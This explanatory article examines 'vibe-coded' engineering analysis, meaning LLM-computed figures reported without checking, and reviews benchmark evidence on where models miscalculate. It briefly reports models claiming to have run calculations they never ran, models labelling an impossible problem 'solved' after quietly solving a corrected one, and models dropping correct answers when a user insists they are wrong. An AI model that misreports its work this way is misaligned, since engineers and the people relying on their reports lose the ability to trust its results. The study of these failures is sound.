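# Vibe-coded engineering analysis: the risks of reporting calculations made by language models without checking the code

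## What is a vibe-coded engineering analysis?

A vibe-coded engineering analysis is an analysis of a physical system that a person gets by chatting with a large language model (LLM) and reports without reading or testing the underlying calculation. An LLM is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. The person might ask how far a floor beam will sag, how much heat a wall loses in January, or how far downwind a gas leak stays dangerous. The model replies with a figure and usually a few lines of working, and the person puts the figure in a report, a paper or a post. Many such figures are right, but the analysis is still vibe-coded if nobody has checked the calculation.

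The strongest language models of late 2026 prove hard theorems, including some that had been open for decades, so there is no longer much doubt that they can calculate. The remaining question is whether a reader can trust a particular number in a particular report, given how it was obtained.

### Where the term comes from

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined "vibe coding" in a post on X on 2 February 2025 (reproduced in O'Toole, 2025). He used it for a way of working in which the programmer talks to a coding tool and can "forget that the code even exists". His example of a request was to reduce the padding on a sidebar. He had called English "the hot new programming language" some years earlier, according to *Communications of the ACM*.

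Many people now use "vibe coding" for any programming with AI help. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, uses the term in its strict sense, where a person tells the model what to build, tries out the result and asks for changes without looking at any of the code. The entry recommends the technique for disposable programs with few users, because the software often has problems with correctness, security and maintenance.

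Vibe coding can work well within those limits. *Vibe coding case study*, by the programmer who blogs as ezyang, describes building a browser tool for querying and charting a database in three days of part-time work and about 150 prompts. ezyang repeatedly used the application, found something broken and asked the model to fix it. A few clicks revealed one early fault, a filter that sent no request when the user pressed the button. When a line chart looked broken on the test data, ezyang went back to reading code to repair it. The tool could only read data, so the worst a remaining bug could do was block a query. ezyang advises looking for projects of this kind, where faulty software does little harm.

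Analysis offers neither of these protections. *The Impending Rise of Vibe Science* (Sengupta, 2025) pointed out a month after Karpathy's post that a programmer who asks for a sidebar's padding to be halved can see at once whether it changed, but a scientific result can seldom be checked this way. Researchers mostly judge whether a plot looks reasonable, follows a known scaling law or stays below a physical limit, and they rarely write those expectations down as tests. If they keep asking a model for changes until the plot looks right, it can easily look right for the wrong reason.

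An error in a calculation can be hard to spot from the result alone. Suppose a steel beam 6 metres long rests on a support at each end and carries 10 kilonewtons per metre. The textbook formula for the sag at the middle is δ = 5wL⁴/(384EI), where w is the load per metre, L the span, E the stiffness of the steel and I a property of the shape of the cross-section. For a common rolled section 300 mm deep (E = 210 GPa, I = 8,356 cm⁴), the formula gives 9.6 mm. Leaving out the 5 gives 1.9 mm. Both look like ordinary beam deflections, but the wrong one makes the beam seem stiffer than it is.

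By August 2025, the practice had spread to theoretical physics, where people were developing theories by chatting with a language model. The 4gravitons blog post *Microdosing Vibe Physics* argued that they had the division of labour backwards, because they supplied the hunches and left the checking to the model, which was bad at checking and had to call other software to do the mathematics. That assessment of the model's ability quickly became outdated, but the use of other software still matters because it affects where a number comes from.

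### How many engineers do this?

Professional bodies have surveyed engineers about their use of AI, but their published figures do not show how many use it for calculations. In *A Transformative Era*, an undated survey by the US National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA), almost 30 percent of respondents reported using AI tools weekly or daily, for work such as administration and design optimisation. Engineers Australia reports that 43 percent of engineers use generative AI at work, according to Australian Manufacturing's *Engineers cite productivity as AI’s biggest impact on profession, survey finds*.

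Use of generative AI in US architecture and engineering occupations seems to be rising fast. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, 63 percent of people in these occupations said they used it for their jobs in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27 percent a year before. The series is noisy (it had dropped from 36 to 27 percent in a single quarter), so the direction is more reliable than the exact level.

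The best available figures on the use of AI for engineering calculations come from an early 2026 survey of about 400 US engineers and engineering students. Omni Calculator, which ran the survey, offers free online calculators and so has an interest in the results. *How developers and engineers are learning to work with AI* (Buntz, 2026) reports that 199 of the 347 respondents who used AI (57 percent) named calculations or problem solving among their most common uses. For a technical maths problem, 40.9 percent turned first to an AI tool and 39.8 percent to an engineering calculator or a manual. The sample includes students, so these shares may not hold for practising engineers.

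Nearly nine in ten of the AI users said they trusted the results only with verification. For just over half, this meant a rough calculation by hand, which can catch an answer of the wrong size but doesn't require reading the AI's calculation. Another 13.8 percent said they trusted a result if the reasoning and steps looked correct. Omni Calculator's *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026) calls this group the "danger zone". An engineer in this group who puts such a result in a report has produced a vibe-coded analysis in the full sense.

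### Three routes from model to number

A figure in a chat reply can come about in three ways, and they leave very different things behind for a reader to check.

**The model predicts the number as text.** In a conversational calculation, a language model writes the digits of "9.6 mm" the same way it writes the words around them. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words and numbers. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Current models often write out a long stretch of intermediate reasoning first, which helps with calculations that take many steps, and the answer may well be correct. But there is no program that would reproduce it, and since the choice of tokens usually involves some chance, asking the same question again may give a different number. If the reply gives all the inputs, a reader can look up the formula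 in a handbook, check the units and redo the sum. Doing so is a new calculation that shows whether the two answers agree.

The Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE), a professional body based in Britain, wrote its guidance on language models with this route in mind. *Calculation models*, in the companion document on LLMs, reprints an answer from GPT-4 that the institution reviewed in June 2025. According to that answer, models "don't 'calculate'; they predict text", and they may invent formulae or clauses of a design code. The institution therefore advises engineers to ask a model for the procedure and its references, and to have a human do the calculation. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, but the advice to look up the equation in the design code itself applies however good the model is.

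**The model runs code out of sight.** Many chat products let the model write a short program and run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment on the provider's machines. The program does the arithmetic, which removes one source of error, and the model uses the output to write its reply. The user sees a sentence containing a number. Some products let the user open the code during the conversation, but a person who has only the report cannot see the program, its inputs or its raw output. That person can check the number only in the ways they could check one the model had predicted as text. They also cannot tell from the wording whether any code was run, because a model can claim to have run a calculation it never ran, which is known as fabricated execution.

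**The model delivers code that the user keeps.** The user saves the program with its inputs and runs it on their own machine. Anyone who receives the files can rerun them to check the reported figure. They can also compare the line containing the beam formula with the textbook, double the span to see whether the sag grows sixteenfold, as L⁴ requires, or run a reference case, which is a problem with a known answer. These checks are called code-level verification, and they catch some faults, though not all, that reading the prose would not reveal.

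An analysis is still vibe-coded if its code was saved but nobody has read it, although somebody could later repair it. This can happen with an agent, which is a language model that can run code, see the output and revise its work over many steps. Agents typically leave behind a folder of files, but a hurried user may copy only the result in the closing summary.

Engineers and scientists have relied for decades on packages whose source code they never read. Sengupta makes the same point and argues that they could do so because someone else had validated the packages. A script that a model has just written for one question has no such history of validation. In engineering practice, it most resembles a homemade spreadsheet. Spreadsheets are the most common calculation tool in structural engineering, with 95 percent of professionals using them regularly, and IStructE's *Calculation models*, in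 the companion document on spreadsheets, gives its highest risk rating only to those that one person builds for a single project and others later reuse, typically without documentation or validation.

### What a conventional calculation record contains

Engineers write their calculations in a set form so that someone else can follow them. The Hanford Vit Plant, a US facility for turning radioactive waste into glass, requires that a technically competent person be able to understand a supplier's analysis and verify its results "without recourse to the originator".

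The contents follow from that. SAIC's *Design Calculations*, a procedure from the American contractor Science Applications International Corporation, asks for:

- the purpose of the calculation;
- the inputs, with the applicable criteria and clearly stated assumptions;
- references, including drawings, codes, standards and any computer program, each with its version;
- the calculation itself, with units, and with a source or derivation for any equation not in common use;
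- results and recommendations.

A second person then signs the calculation. At the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, a checker who signs the *Calculation Form* confirms, among other things, that the assumptions are reasonable, the method is appropriate and the results make sense given the inputs. IStructE's *Calculation model design and check certificate* has three roles: a designer who checks their own work, a technical manager who reviews the package, and a checking engineer who may do anything from reviewing the overall process to checking every element in detail. *Engineering Calculations*, a procedure used by the Hanford site cleanup contractor CPCCo, requires checking and approval even for "simple calculations" such as an area or a unit conversion, though an email is enough.

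The formality has a historical reason. Calculation by hand was slow, and IStructE's *Technology and digital* says this gave designers time to reconsider their model. Computers removed that time, so the profession needed formal methods of assessment to make up for it. A chat reply leaves even less time to think, because the user no longer has to choose a formula or set up a model.

A chat transcript falls short of this standard. Suppose an engineer asks how much a 6-metre steel beam will sag under 10 kilonewtons per metre. The question leaves out the cross-section and how the ends are supported, so the model has to supply both, and the transcript may not state its choices. The transcript may name the product but not the version of the model. It may describe a method, but a description is weaker evidence than the method itself. It also has no checker. engineers.scot's *Modelling process*, a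 guide to structural modelling, separates the "solution", the raw output of the computer, from the "accepted output", which someone has assessed and approved for use. A vibe-coded analysis reports the raw output without this assessment.

*Calculation models* (Lockhart, 2026), IStructE's guide to the subject, calls calculations "a record of professional judgment", and that judgment can fail even when the paperwork is complete. *Digital reflections* (Lockhart, 2026) summarises a review of more than 900 confidential reports on structural safety, in which calculation errors accounted for 22 percent. The figure is not a rate of wrong calculations, because people chose to send in those reports. The advantage of a conventional record is that another engineer can find the mistake in it, and that somebody has agreed to answer for the result.

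### Verification, validation and silent errors

Engineers check a calculation for two kinds of error. **Verification** means showing that the calculation correctly solves its stated equations. If a program is supposed to use the formula for a beam resting freely on two supports but omits the factor of 5, it returns a sag of 1.9 mm instead of 9.6 mm, and checking it against a single textbook case exposes the error. **Validation** means showing that the equations describe the real system well enough for the purpose. If the program instead uses the formula for a beam whose ends are clamped so that they cannot rotate, δ = wL⁴/(384EI), it again returns 1.9 mm. The calculation is now mathematically correct and agrees with every textbook case for clamped beams, but the real beam rests freely on its supports and still sags 9.6 mm. Finding this error requires knowing how the builders will support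 the beam.

Either mistake is a **silent error**, a wrong result with no crash, warning or other visible sign. A program that models the wrong supports finishes normally and prints a normal-looking number, whereas dividing by zero would stop the program and alert the user.

A formula can also be right for one beam and wrong for another, because it holds only within a range of conditions, called its **regime of validity**. The beam formula leaves out the additional sag from shear, the tendency of neighbouring slices of the beam to slide past one another. For a solid rectangular steel bar twenty times as long as it is deep, shear adds about 0.6 percent to the calculated sag, which is negligible. For a bar only twice as long as it is deep, it adds roughly 60 percent. The formula still produces a result for the short bar, and a program built on it will give no warning unless its author, human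 or model, has written one in.

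## How often are the numbers wrong?

Silent errors in published reports are hard to count because finding them requires redoing the calculations. Most measurements of how often language models miscalculate therefore come from benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. Scores have risen quickly. In late 2025, widely used models got between 45 and 63 percent of the questions right on two benchmarks. By October 2026, the best models solved nearly every standard mechanics problem researchers gave them, while some other models released that year still got a third wrong.

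### Everyday calculations in late 2025

In October 2025, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues tested five chatbots on 500 everyday calculation questions in *The ORCA Benchmark*. Most of the team work for the calculator company Omni Calculator, which has an interest in the result. Each question matched one of the company's calculators, whose output was taken as the correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the most right (63 percent), followed by Grok 4 (62.8), DeepSeek V3.2 (52.0), ChatGPT-5 (49.4) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (45.2).

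The marking was stricter than an engineer's would have been. An answer counted only if it exactly matched the calculator's result after rounding, so Gemini was marked wrong for giving a body mass index of 31.8 instead of 31.9. Rounding and precision errors made up 35 percent of all errors, and calculation mistakes another 33 percent. If the rounding and precision errors had counted as correct, the average score would have risen from about 54 to about 70 percent. The remaining errors would matter at any tolerance, including the 13 percent that came from a wrong formula or method and the 12 percent that came from a wrong assumption.

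Only 27 of the questions concerned engineering and construction, too few to say much about the field. Scores were lowest overall on the 128 physics questions, from 27 to 44 percent. At least one physics answer marked wrong looks defensible. The question gave the stiffness properties of a composite material and asked for its stress concentration factor, the ratio of the peak stress near a hole or notch to the stress elsewhere. ChatGPT-5 replied that the information was insufficient. The expected answer, 1.3924, is close to what the standard formula gives for a plate with a round hole, but the question doesn't mention a hole.

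### Textbook engineering problems

*EngChain* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) is a test closer to engineering coursework, built from 90 templates covering chemical, electrical and mechanical engineering. Each template is a short program that draws random inputs from a realistic range, computes the answer with the governing equations and checks that the result is physically plausible, for instance that a stress is below the strength of the material. It then writes out the question and a worked solution. The numbers are new each time, so a model cannot just reproduce an answer from its training data.

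Eleven models each answered 1,350 of these questions, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 1 percent of the correct value. Scores ranged from 52 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 63 percent for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini. Most models scored 60 to 70 percent on the easier problems but only 40 to 50 percent on advanced ones, which can require solving differential equations or integrating numerically.

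On newer tests of standard mechanics, the best models make few mistakes or none. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested models on 52 mechanics problems, each on a single topic, without access to code or the internet. Four models solved all 52: GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Most of the others solved at least 45, but Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 13 and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved 11.

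*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 200 problems about trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars such as those in a roof or a bridge. Each problem came with a drawing. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.0 percent and GPT-5.6 Luna 64.5 percent. An earlier evaluation cited in the paper found that GPT-4 correctly answered only 14 percent of the statics questions in a set from a civil engineering exam.

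The choice of model now matters more than how recent it is. Models released in July 2026 solved between 64.5 and 95.5 percent of the trusses. Even a strong model can get routine problems wrong. Fable 5.1 solved all of Yang and Wang's standard problems but only 86 percent of the trusses. When it failed, it had typically stopped reasoning well before its output limit and returned a complete but wrong answer. Apostolakis and colleagues suggest that it may have spent too little effort on problems it treated as routine, though they ran each model only once per problem.

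Scores spread out again on harder problems. Yang and Wang also wrote 25 problems in which two kinds of behaviour interact, such as a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down, so one end may lift off. Models solved between 0 and 25 of these problems. Seven models solved at least 22, but the set is too small to rank them, since a score of 23 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 75 to 98 percent. On *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of research problems about materials, GPT-6 Astra earned 53.7 percent of the available score. Answers on this benchmark come in several formats, so the score doesn't measure only numerical accuracy.

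### Right numbers from weak reasoning

A correct final answer can follow from faulty working, which is harder to score than a wrong number. Gull and colleagues matched the steps of each answer against the template's worked solution, and no model scored above 20 percent. These scores understate the quality of the reasoning, because most of the mismatches were not mistakes. An AI judge reviewed 4,118 mismatches from Gemini 2.5 Pro and classed 74 percent as valid alternatives. Of the genuine errors, 59 percent were conceptual, such as a misapplied principle or a wrong formula, and 14 percent were calculation slips.

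*TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) measured the reasoning separately. Its 420 problems come from a graduate textbook and concern the heat shields of hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than about five times the speed of sound. To estimate the heat flow at the vehicle's nose, a common task in this field, an engineer has to identify the type of flow, choose a formula that holds for it and keep the units consistent across seven parameters. A mistake in any of these steps can still produce a believable number, and two mistakes can cancel and produce the right one.

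They therefore gave each answer two scores. One depends only on how far the number is from the reference value. The other rates the reasoning from 0 to 100 on eight criteria, with the most weight on the choice of formula. An AI judge assigned the reasoning scores after it had shown substantial agreement with a human expert on 62 items. The table gives results for six of the models, which are a generation or more behind the current leaders. A number counts as right if it is within 10 percent of the reference value, and reasoning counts as sound if it scores at least 70.

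| Model | Within 1% | Off by 1 to 10% | Off by 50% or more, or missing | Right number, weak reasoning | Wrong number, sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.9% | 29.0% | 9.3% | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| GLM-5 | 47.1% | 29.3% | 9.8% | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 43.1% | 28.1% | 18.8% | 13.8% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.9% | 24.3% | 19.3% | 11.9% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 28.3% | 23.3% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
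| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 9.8% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 9.5% | 7.1% |

For most of these models, roughly a fifth of the problems had either a right number with weak reasoning or a wrong number with sound reasoning. The column for right numbers with weak reasoning gives shares of all problems, so it understates the risk to someone who has only the number. Among the right answers alone, about one in six from GPT-5.2 had weak reasoning, as did nearly one in four from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two in five from Gemini 3 Flash.

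A correct but terse solution can lose marks for reasoning, because the criteria include clear presentation and interpretation of the result. In other cases the physics was wrong. One problem asked for a proof that the pressure on a body, suitably scaled, stops depending on speed at very high speeds. GPT-5.2 reached the right conclusion with a theory that holds only for moderate supersonic speeds, and it scored 20 out of 100. A formula used outside the range where it holds may give an acceptable figure for one set of inputs and a badly wrong one when somebody reuses the method at a different speed.

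### From a benchmark score to a real report

A benchmark score averages over many questions, so it can hide large variation in a model's answers to any one of them. Yang and Wang gave GPT-6 Sol their 25 hard problems three times. It solved 24 at least once but only 16 all three times. A person who asks once and reports the answer can't tell whether the problem is one of the 16.

Benchmark problems also try to state everything needed to solve them. Real requests often leave something out, as in the earlier example of a floor beam whose cross-section and supports the engineer never mentioned. The model then has to guess what's missing, and a wrong guess can make the answer wrong even if the arithmetic is right. One ORCA question described seven LEDs connected in parallel with a resistor, "subject to" 12 volts and 5 milliamps, and asked how much power the resistor turns into heat. The expected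 answer was 42 milliwatts, which treats 5 milliamps as the total current. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it as the current through each LED and answered 294 milliwatts, seven times as much. In a real project, an engineer would have to check the circuit to know which interpretation was right.

Sometimes the request contains a mistake. Yang and Wang tested language models on such requests using 30 pairs of problems, each with a solvable version and one they made impossible by changing a single value or assumption. In one pair, the mechanics of a beam on a bed imply that its left end lifts by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version includes a gauge reading that puts the same end 2.84 mm down. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and declined to solve the problem, while Claude Haiku 4.5 based its answer on the gauge reading.

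A model that solved more of the hard problems did not always reject more of the impossible ones. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the 25 hard problems but rejected only 7 of the 30 impossible ones, whereas GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28. Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject the impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model mentioned the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still labelled the original "solved". Anyone who copies only the number from such a reply leaves out the warning.

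Rejection rates also varied between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 when Yang and Wang repeated the test with the same prompts about a day later. They could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its answers vary that much anyway.

Yang and Wang's follow-up, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), rules out poor arithmetic as the main cause of these failures. They set loads on a steel beam at known amounts above and below its collapse load. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected at most 2 of 20 impossible loads, and accepted some that were 10 or 30 percent too high. When asked separately for the collapse load, the same models typically got it right to within about 0.01 percent. On a new set of designs, Opus 5 and Gemini rejected every impossible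 one when asked only whether the beam could carry the load, including designs they had accepted when asked for a full set of results. A user can ask that question separately before requesting any numbers. The newest models may need less help, since Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each failed to reject at most 1 of 70 impossible designs.

Benchmarks normally score a model's first reply, but a vibe-coded analysis comes from a conversation, in which the user may challenge the model's answer. Apostolakis and colleagues showed models a correct truss solution from a simulated student who insisted that it was wrong. Among problems the models had already solved, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution in 1.6 percent of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in 50 percent. They did not test how often the models reject correct work when asked neutrally, so the student's insistence may not have caused all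 of these rejections. Still, a user who wrongly disputes a model's correct answer may lead it to change that answer.

Some of these gaps can make benchmarks too pessimistic. Yang and Wang banned tools, so a model that can run code may do better than their scores suggest. Answer keys also contain mistakes. An audit that Yang and Wang cite revised almost half the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge.

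### Errors over many steps

An analysis may involve dozens of steps, such as looking up a property, converting a unit or applying a formula. If each step is correct with probability p and errors are independent, the chance of completing t steps without an error is pᵗ. At 99 percent per step, a 50-step analysis has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent, chance of being free of errors. To raise that to 95 percent, the model could make no more than about one error per thousand steps.

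*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps H that a model can complete with a chosen success rate s, when its accuracy per step is p: H ≈ ln(s)/ln(p). A small gain in accuracy per step makes much longer analyses feasible. A model has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step, and about 690 at 99.9 percent.

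The formula needs accuracy per step, but a benchmark score measures accuracy per problem, and a problem usually takes several steps. If a typical truss problem takes ten, GPT-6 Astra's 97 percent per problem corresponds to about 99.7 percent per step, and an analysis of 50 similar steps would be free of error about 86 percent of the time. Putting 97 percent straight into the formula would wrongly give 22 percent.

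The assumption of independence is a simplification, because one misunderstanding can cause errors in many steps. If a model misreads one request in a hundred, gets every step of that analysis wrong, and makes no other mistakes, each step is still right 99 percent of the time. But 99 percent of the analyses are free of error, rather than the 60 percent expected under independence. For the same error rate per step, clustered errors affect fewer analyses but more steps in each.

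A model's earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each paired with a whole number. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. The researchers then inserted errors into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more often the models got later steps wrong.

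Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, and they completed many more steps. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode could carry out more than 2,100 steps of the task in a single reply. Such models may also find and correct their mistakes, which the formula does not account for.

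## Which physical errors do strong models still make?

Language models that can keep a running total over thousands of steps still get physics problems wrong, usually because they choose the wrong method. The most detailed evidence comes from atmospheric science. Many formulas in this field are valid only in a narrow range of cases, such as particles of a certain size, waves of a certain length or a certain kind of weather.

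### A benchmark that runs the model's code

AtmosCoder-Bench, a benchmark from August 2026, contains 436 calculation problems from 13 textbooks. For each problem, the model writes a Python function called `solve()`, and the researchers run it and grade the result. An answer is correct if it is within 5 percent of the reference value after any unit conversion, and a problem counts as solved only if every quantity it asks for is correct. If the program doesn't run, the model receives the error message and can try again, up to five attempts, but it can't retry if the program runs and returns a wrong number.

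The researchers wanted to test the choice of method, so they left formulas and constants that a specialist would know out of the problem statements. To produce the reference answers, they had models from three developers solve each problem without seeing the book's answer. They compared the results with the book's answer if there was one, and an expert then redid the calculation.

They tested nine models, seven of them both with and without reasoning before the answer, and ran each of the 16 configurations on the whole problem set three times. Scores ranged from 97.6 percent for GPT-5.5 with reasoning to 41.1 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B, a much older model. Reasoning raised the scores of all seven models tested both ways, by 3 to 14 points. Even the top scorer, which solved 99.5 percent of the problems at least once, solved only 94.7 percent in all three runs.

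These scores did not come from memorised answers. When the researchers drew new input values for 346 of the problems, accuracy changed by less than 3 points in either direction, which is within chance variation. A model that knows the method can generally apply it to new numbers.

The best models' scores are probably somewhat too high. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two top scorers, also helped to produce the reference answers, and where a book printed no answer, the researchers kept only problems those models could solve. They also dropped problems with more than one defensible answer, although such problems make up much of engineering work. But newer models have since replaced most of those tested. The benchmark has no problems about structures or machines. The closest is a side test of 54 soil mechanics problems, on which four of the five models tested scored 94 to 96 percent.

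### The same problems in prose

Six of the configurations also solved the problems in conversational prose, and their accuracy was within about 3 percentage points of what they achieved with code. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 95.6 percent in prose and 97.6 percent in code, while DeepSeek V4 Flash without reasoning did slightly better in prose. Prose used between 1.3 and 2.1 times as many tokens as code.

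The small difference makes sense if most errors come from the method, because a model that uses the wrong formula in prose will use it just as readily in a program. Prose allows some extra mistakes, where the model writes the right equation but then doesn't follow it.

Strong models sometimes stop an iterative calculation too early. The speed at which an electric field pulls a charged particle through air depends on the particle's charge and diameter. In one problem, the task was to find how wide a particle with two charges must be to move as fast as a 100-nanometre particle with one charge. The equation includes a correction factor that depends on the unknown diameter, so the solver has to guess a value, substitute it and repeat until the result settles at 151.6 nanometres. In one set of prose runs, GPT-5.5 without reasoning wrote the correct equation but stopped after a single pass and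 answered 178.7. DeepSeek V4 Flash stopped at 161.8 and Qwen 3.6 27B at 160.0, both with reasoning. In other runs, most of the same models did iterate. Across all runs, the models succeeded in 12 of 18 attempts in prose and 13 of 18 in code.

Models made more errors with minus signs. In a problem about moisture near a cloud droplet, they had to calculate the flow of water vapour, which by Fick's law is minus the diffusivity times the gradient. The sign shows which way the vapour moves. It was kept in 14 of 18 programs but in only 6 of 18 prose answers. Models that dropped it typically wrote the law with its minus sign, then said they were calculating the magnitude and reported a positive number.

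### Four recurring mistakes

The researchers went through the hardest problems by hand and found four kinds of mistake that kept coming back.

Models make errors at many different points in long calculations with mixed units. One problem asks how far the humidity in a growing cloud rises above saturation, given the size of its droplets, the mass of water they hold and the speed of the rising air. The solver has to find the number of droplets per cubic metre, convert it to a number per kilogram of air, and balance the vapour that becomes available as the air cools against the vapour the droplets take up. The inputs are in micrometres, grams per cubic metre and kilopascals. The correct answer is 0.52 percent, which 12 of 48 attempts found. The wrong answers spanned more than 40 orders of magnitude, and none except zero appeared more than once. Part of the reason may be that the calculation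 cubes the droplet radius, so forgetting to convert micrometres to metres changes the number of droplets by a factor of 10¹⁸. The largest of these errors are the least dangerous, because few people would report a humidity that far out.

Broken conservation laws are harder to see. In another problem, air flows towards the centre of a storm at 3 metres per second through the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, at a radius of 500 km. The problem asks how fast the air rises. All the air that enters through the side of this flat cylinder must leave through the top, so

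u × 2πRh = w × πR², which gives w = 2uh/R = 0.012 m/s,

where u is the inward speed, h the depth of the layer, R the radius and w the upward speed. In 11 of the 16 configurations, the model at some point used w = uh/R and got half the right value. That formula would be correct for a straight channel of length R with air entering at one end. Its units are consistent and 0.006 m/s is a believable updraft, so neither a unit check nor a glance at the size of the answer would catch the mistake.

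Models also choose formulas that do not hold for the problem in hand. Rossby waves are very long, slow waves that the Earth's rotation produces in the ocean and the atmosphere. In an ocean of depth H, their speed is

c = −β/(k² + f²/gH),

where k is 2π divided by the wavelength, g is gravity, and f and β describe the Earth's rotation at the given latitude. A shorter textbook formula leaves out f²/gH. For a wave 1,000 km long in water 4 km deep at latitude 45°, this changes the speed by less than 1 percent. The benchmark's wave is 10,000 km long, and there the missing term is about two-thirds as large as k². The correct speed is 24.3 m/s westward. DeepSeek V4 Flash without reasoning used the short formula in all three of its prose runs, dropped the minus sign as well, and answered 41.0 m/s eastward. GPT-5.5 with reasoning used the full formula every time.

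Even when a problem names the formula, a model may not reproduce it exactly from memory. One problem asked for the amount of sea spray at a given wind speed according to a 1986 paper, whose formula has about half a dozen fitted coefficients. Eleven of the 16 configurations failed it.

The remaining mistake is to calculate a quantity closely related to the one requested. A model may take a radius for a diameter, or give a wave's amplitude when the question asks for its peak-to-peak height, which is twice as large. One problem describes a cloud of particles averaging 5 micrometres by weight and asks what fraction is smaller than 1 micrometre, both by weight and by number. The answers are about 2 percent by weight and 65 percent by number, because the small particles are numerous but weigh very little. Ten of the 16 configurations got at least one answer wrong. Using the 2 percent figure where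 particle counts matter, such as in choosing an air filter, would underestimate the fine dust by a factor of about thirty.

Different models often make the same mistake. On a problem about how the Earth's rotation affects gravity, 27 of 48 attempts returned exactly half the correct value because the models treated the Earth as a rigid sphere. Only 8 attempts were correct. A user who asked several models this question and took the most common answer would have become more confident in a wrong number.

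### Problems with one changed condition

To test models' choice of method separately from their general ability, the researchers built 67 trap problems. Each changes one condition of an ordinary benchmark problem, called its parent, so that the usual method no longer applies. They worked out in advance what answer the usual method would give to each changed problem, so they could tell whether a model had used that method or failed in some other way.

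Some of the changes are tiny. One parent problem uses the term "east wind", which in meteorology means a wind from the east. The trap changes this to "eastward wind", which blows towards the east, so the temperature falls instead of rising. In 8 of 27 runs, models still gave the sign from the parent problem.

The table shows how often each configuration failed a trap when it had solved the parent.

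| Configuration | Score on the 436 ordinary problems | Traps failed after solving the parent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 97.6% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 96.0% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning | 91.1% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.8% | 7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, reasoning | 88.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.7% | 21% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 79.4% | 21% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, reasoning | 76.9% | 29% |
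| Qwen 3.5 9B | 63.4% | 36% |

Stronger models fell for fewer traps, and reasoning helped every model tested both with and without it. The best model's 3 percent failure rate is probably too low, though, because GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 traps and the researchers kept a trap only if a leading model could find the correct answer.

The hardest traps were those where a formula is used outside the conditions in which it is valid. The nine configurations together solved 42 percent of them, compared with 87 percent of the traps about averaging. In the clearest case, two balls 4 cm wide rest on a frictionless surface at latitude 43° north, with their centres 8 cm apart. Someone pushes them straight at each other at equal speeds. The Earth's rotation bends both paths slightly, and the task is to find the speed at which the balls just miss.

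The usual method assumes the balls meet halfway and sets their combined sideways drift at that point equal to one diameter. This gives v = fS²/(4d), where f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation, S is the distance between the centres and d is the diameter. The method works well for balls that start far apart, but these two are so close that they would touch long before the halfway point. An exact treatment of their paths gives v = f(S² − d²)/(4d). At a hundred diameters apart, the two formulas differ by 0.01 percent. At two diameters apart, the usual formula gives 3.98 millionths of a metre per second instead of 2.98, which is a third too high. Seven of the nine configurations returned the predicted wrong value at least once. Of the 27 runs, 18 returned that value and only 5 were correct.

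A program can misuse a quantity even when its comments describe it correctly. One trap gives the average flow of heat through a layer of air, but the formula needs the flow at the ground, which is twice as large. GPT-5.5 correctly labelled the number as a layer average in a code comment, then used it in the formula as the value at the ground. The result was 2.80 m/s instead of 3.53, an error that someone reading only the comments would have missed.

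Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, looked into why this happens. They collected 72 physical relationships, each with a standard formula and a known condition under which it fails, and wrote matching problems with and without that condition. Stokes' law, for example, gives the speed at which a dust particle settles through air. It treats the air as a continuous fluid, an approximation that becomes inaccurate once the particle is about as small as the distance an air molecule travels between collisions. For one such particle, the law gives 4.16 micrometres per second, but the correct speed is 7.16.

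In 16 configurations of smaller, openly available models, accuracy was 13 to 57 points lower where the standard formula doesn't apply than where it does. Between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers were within 2 percent of the formula's result. Larger models without reasoning had the same weakness, with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M3 losing 12 to 32 points.

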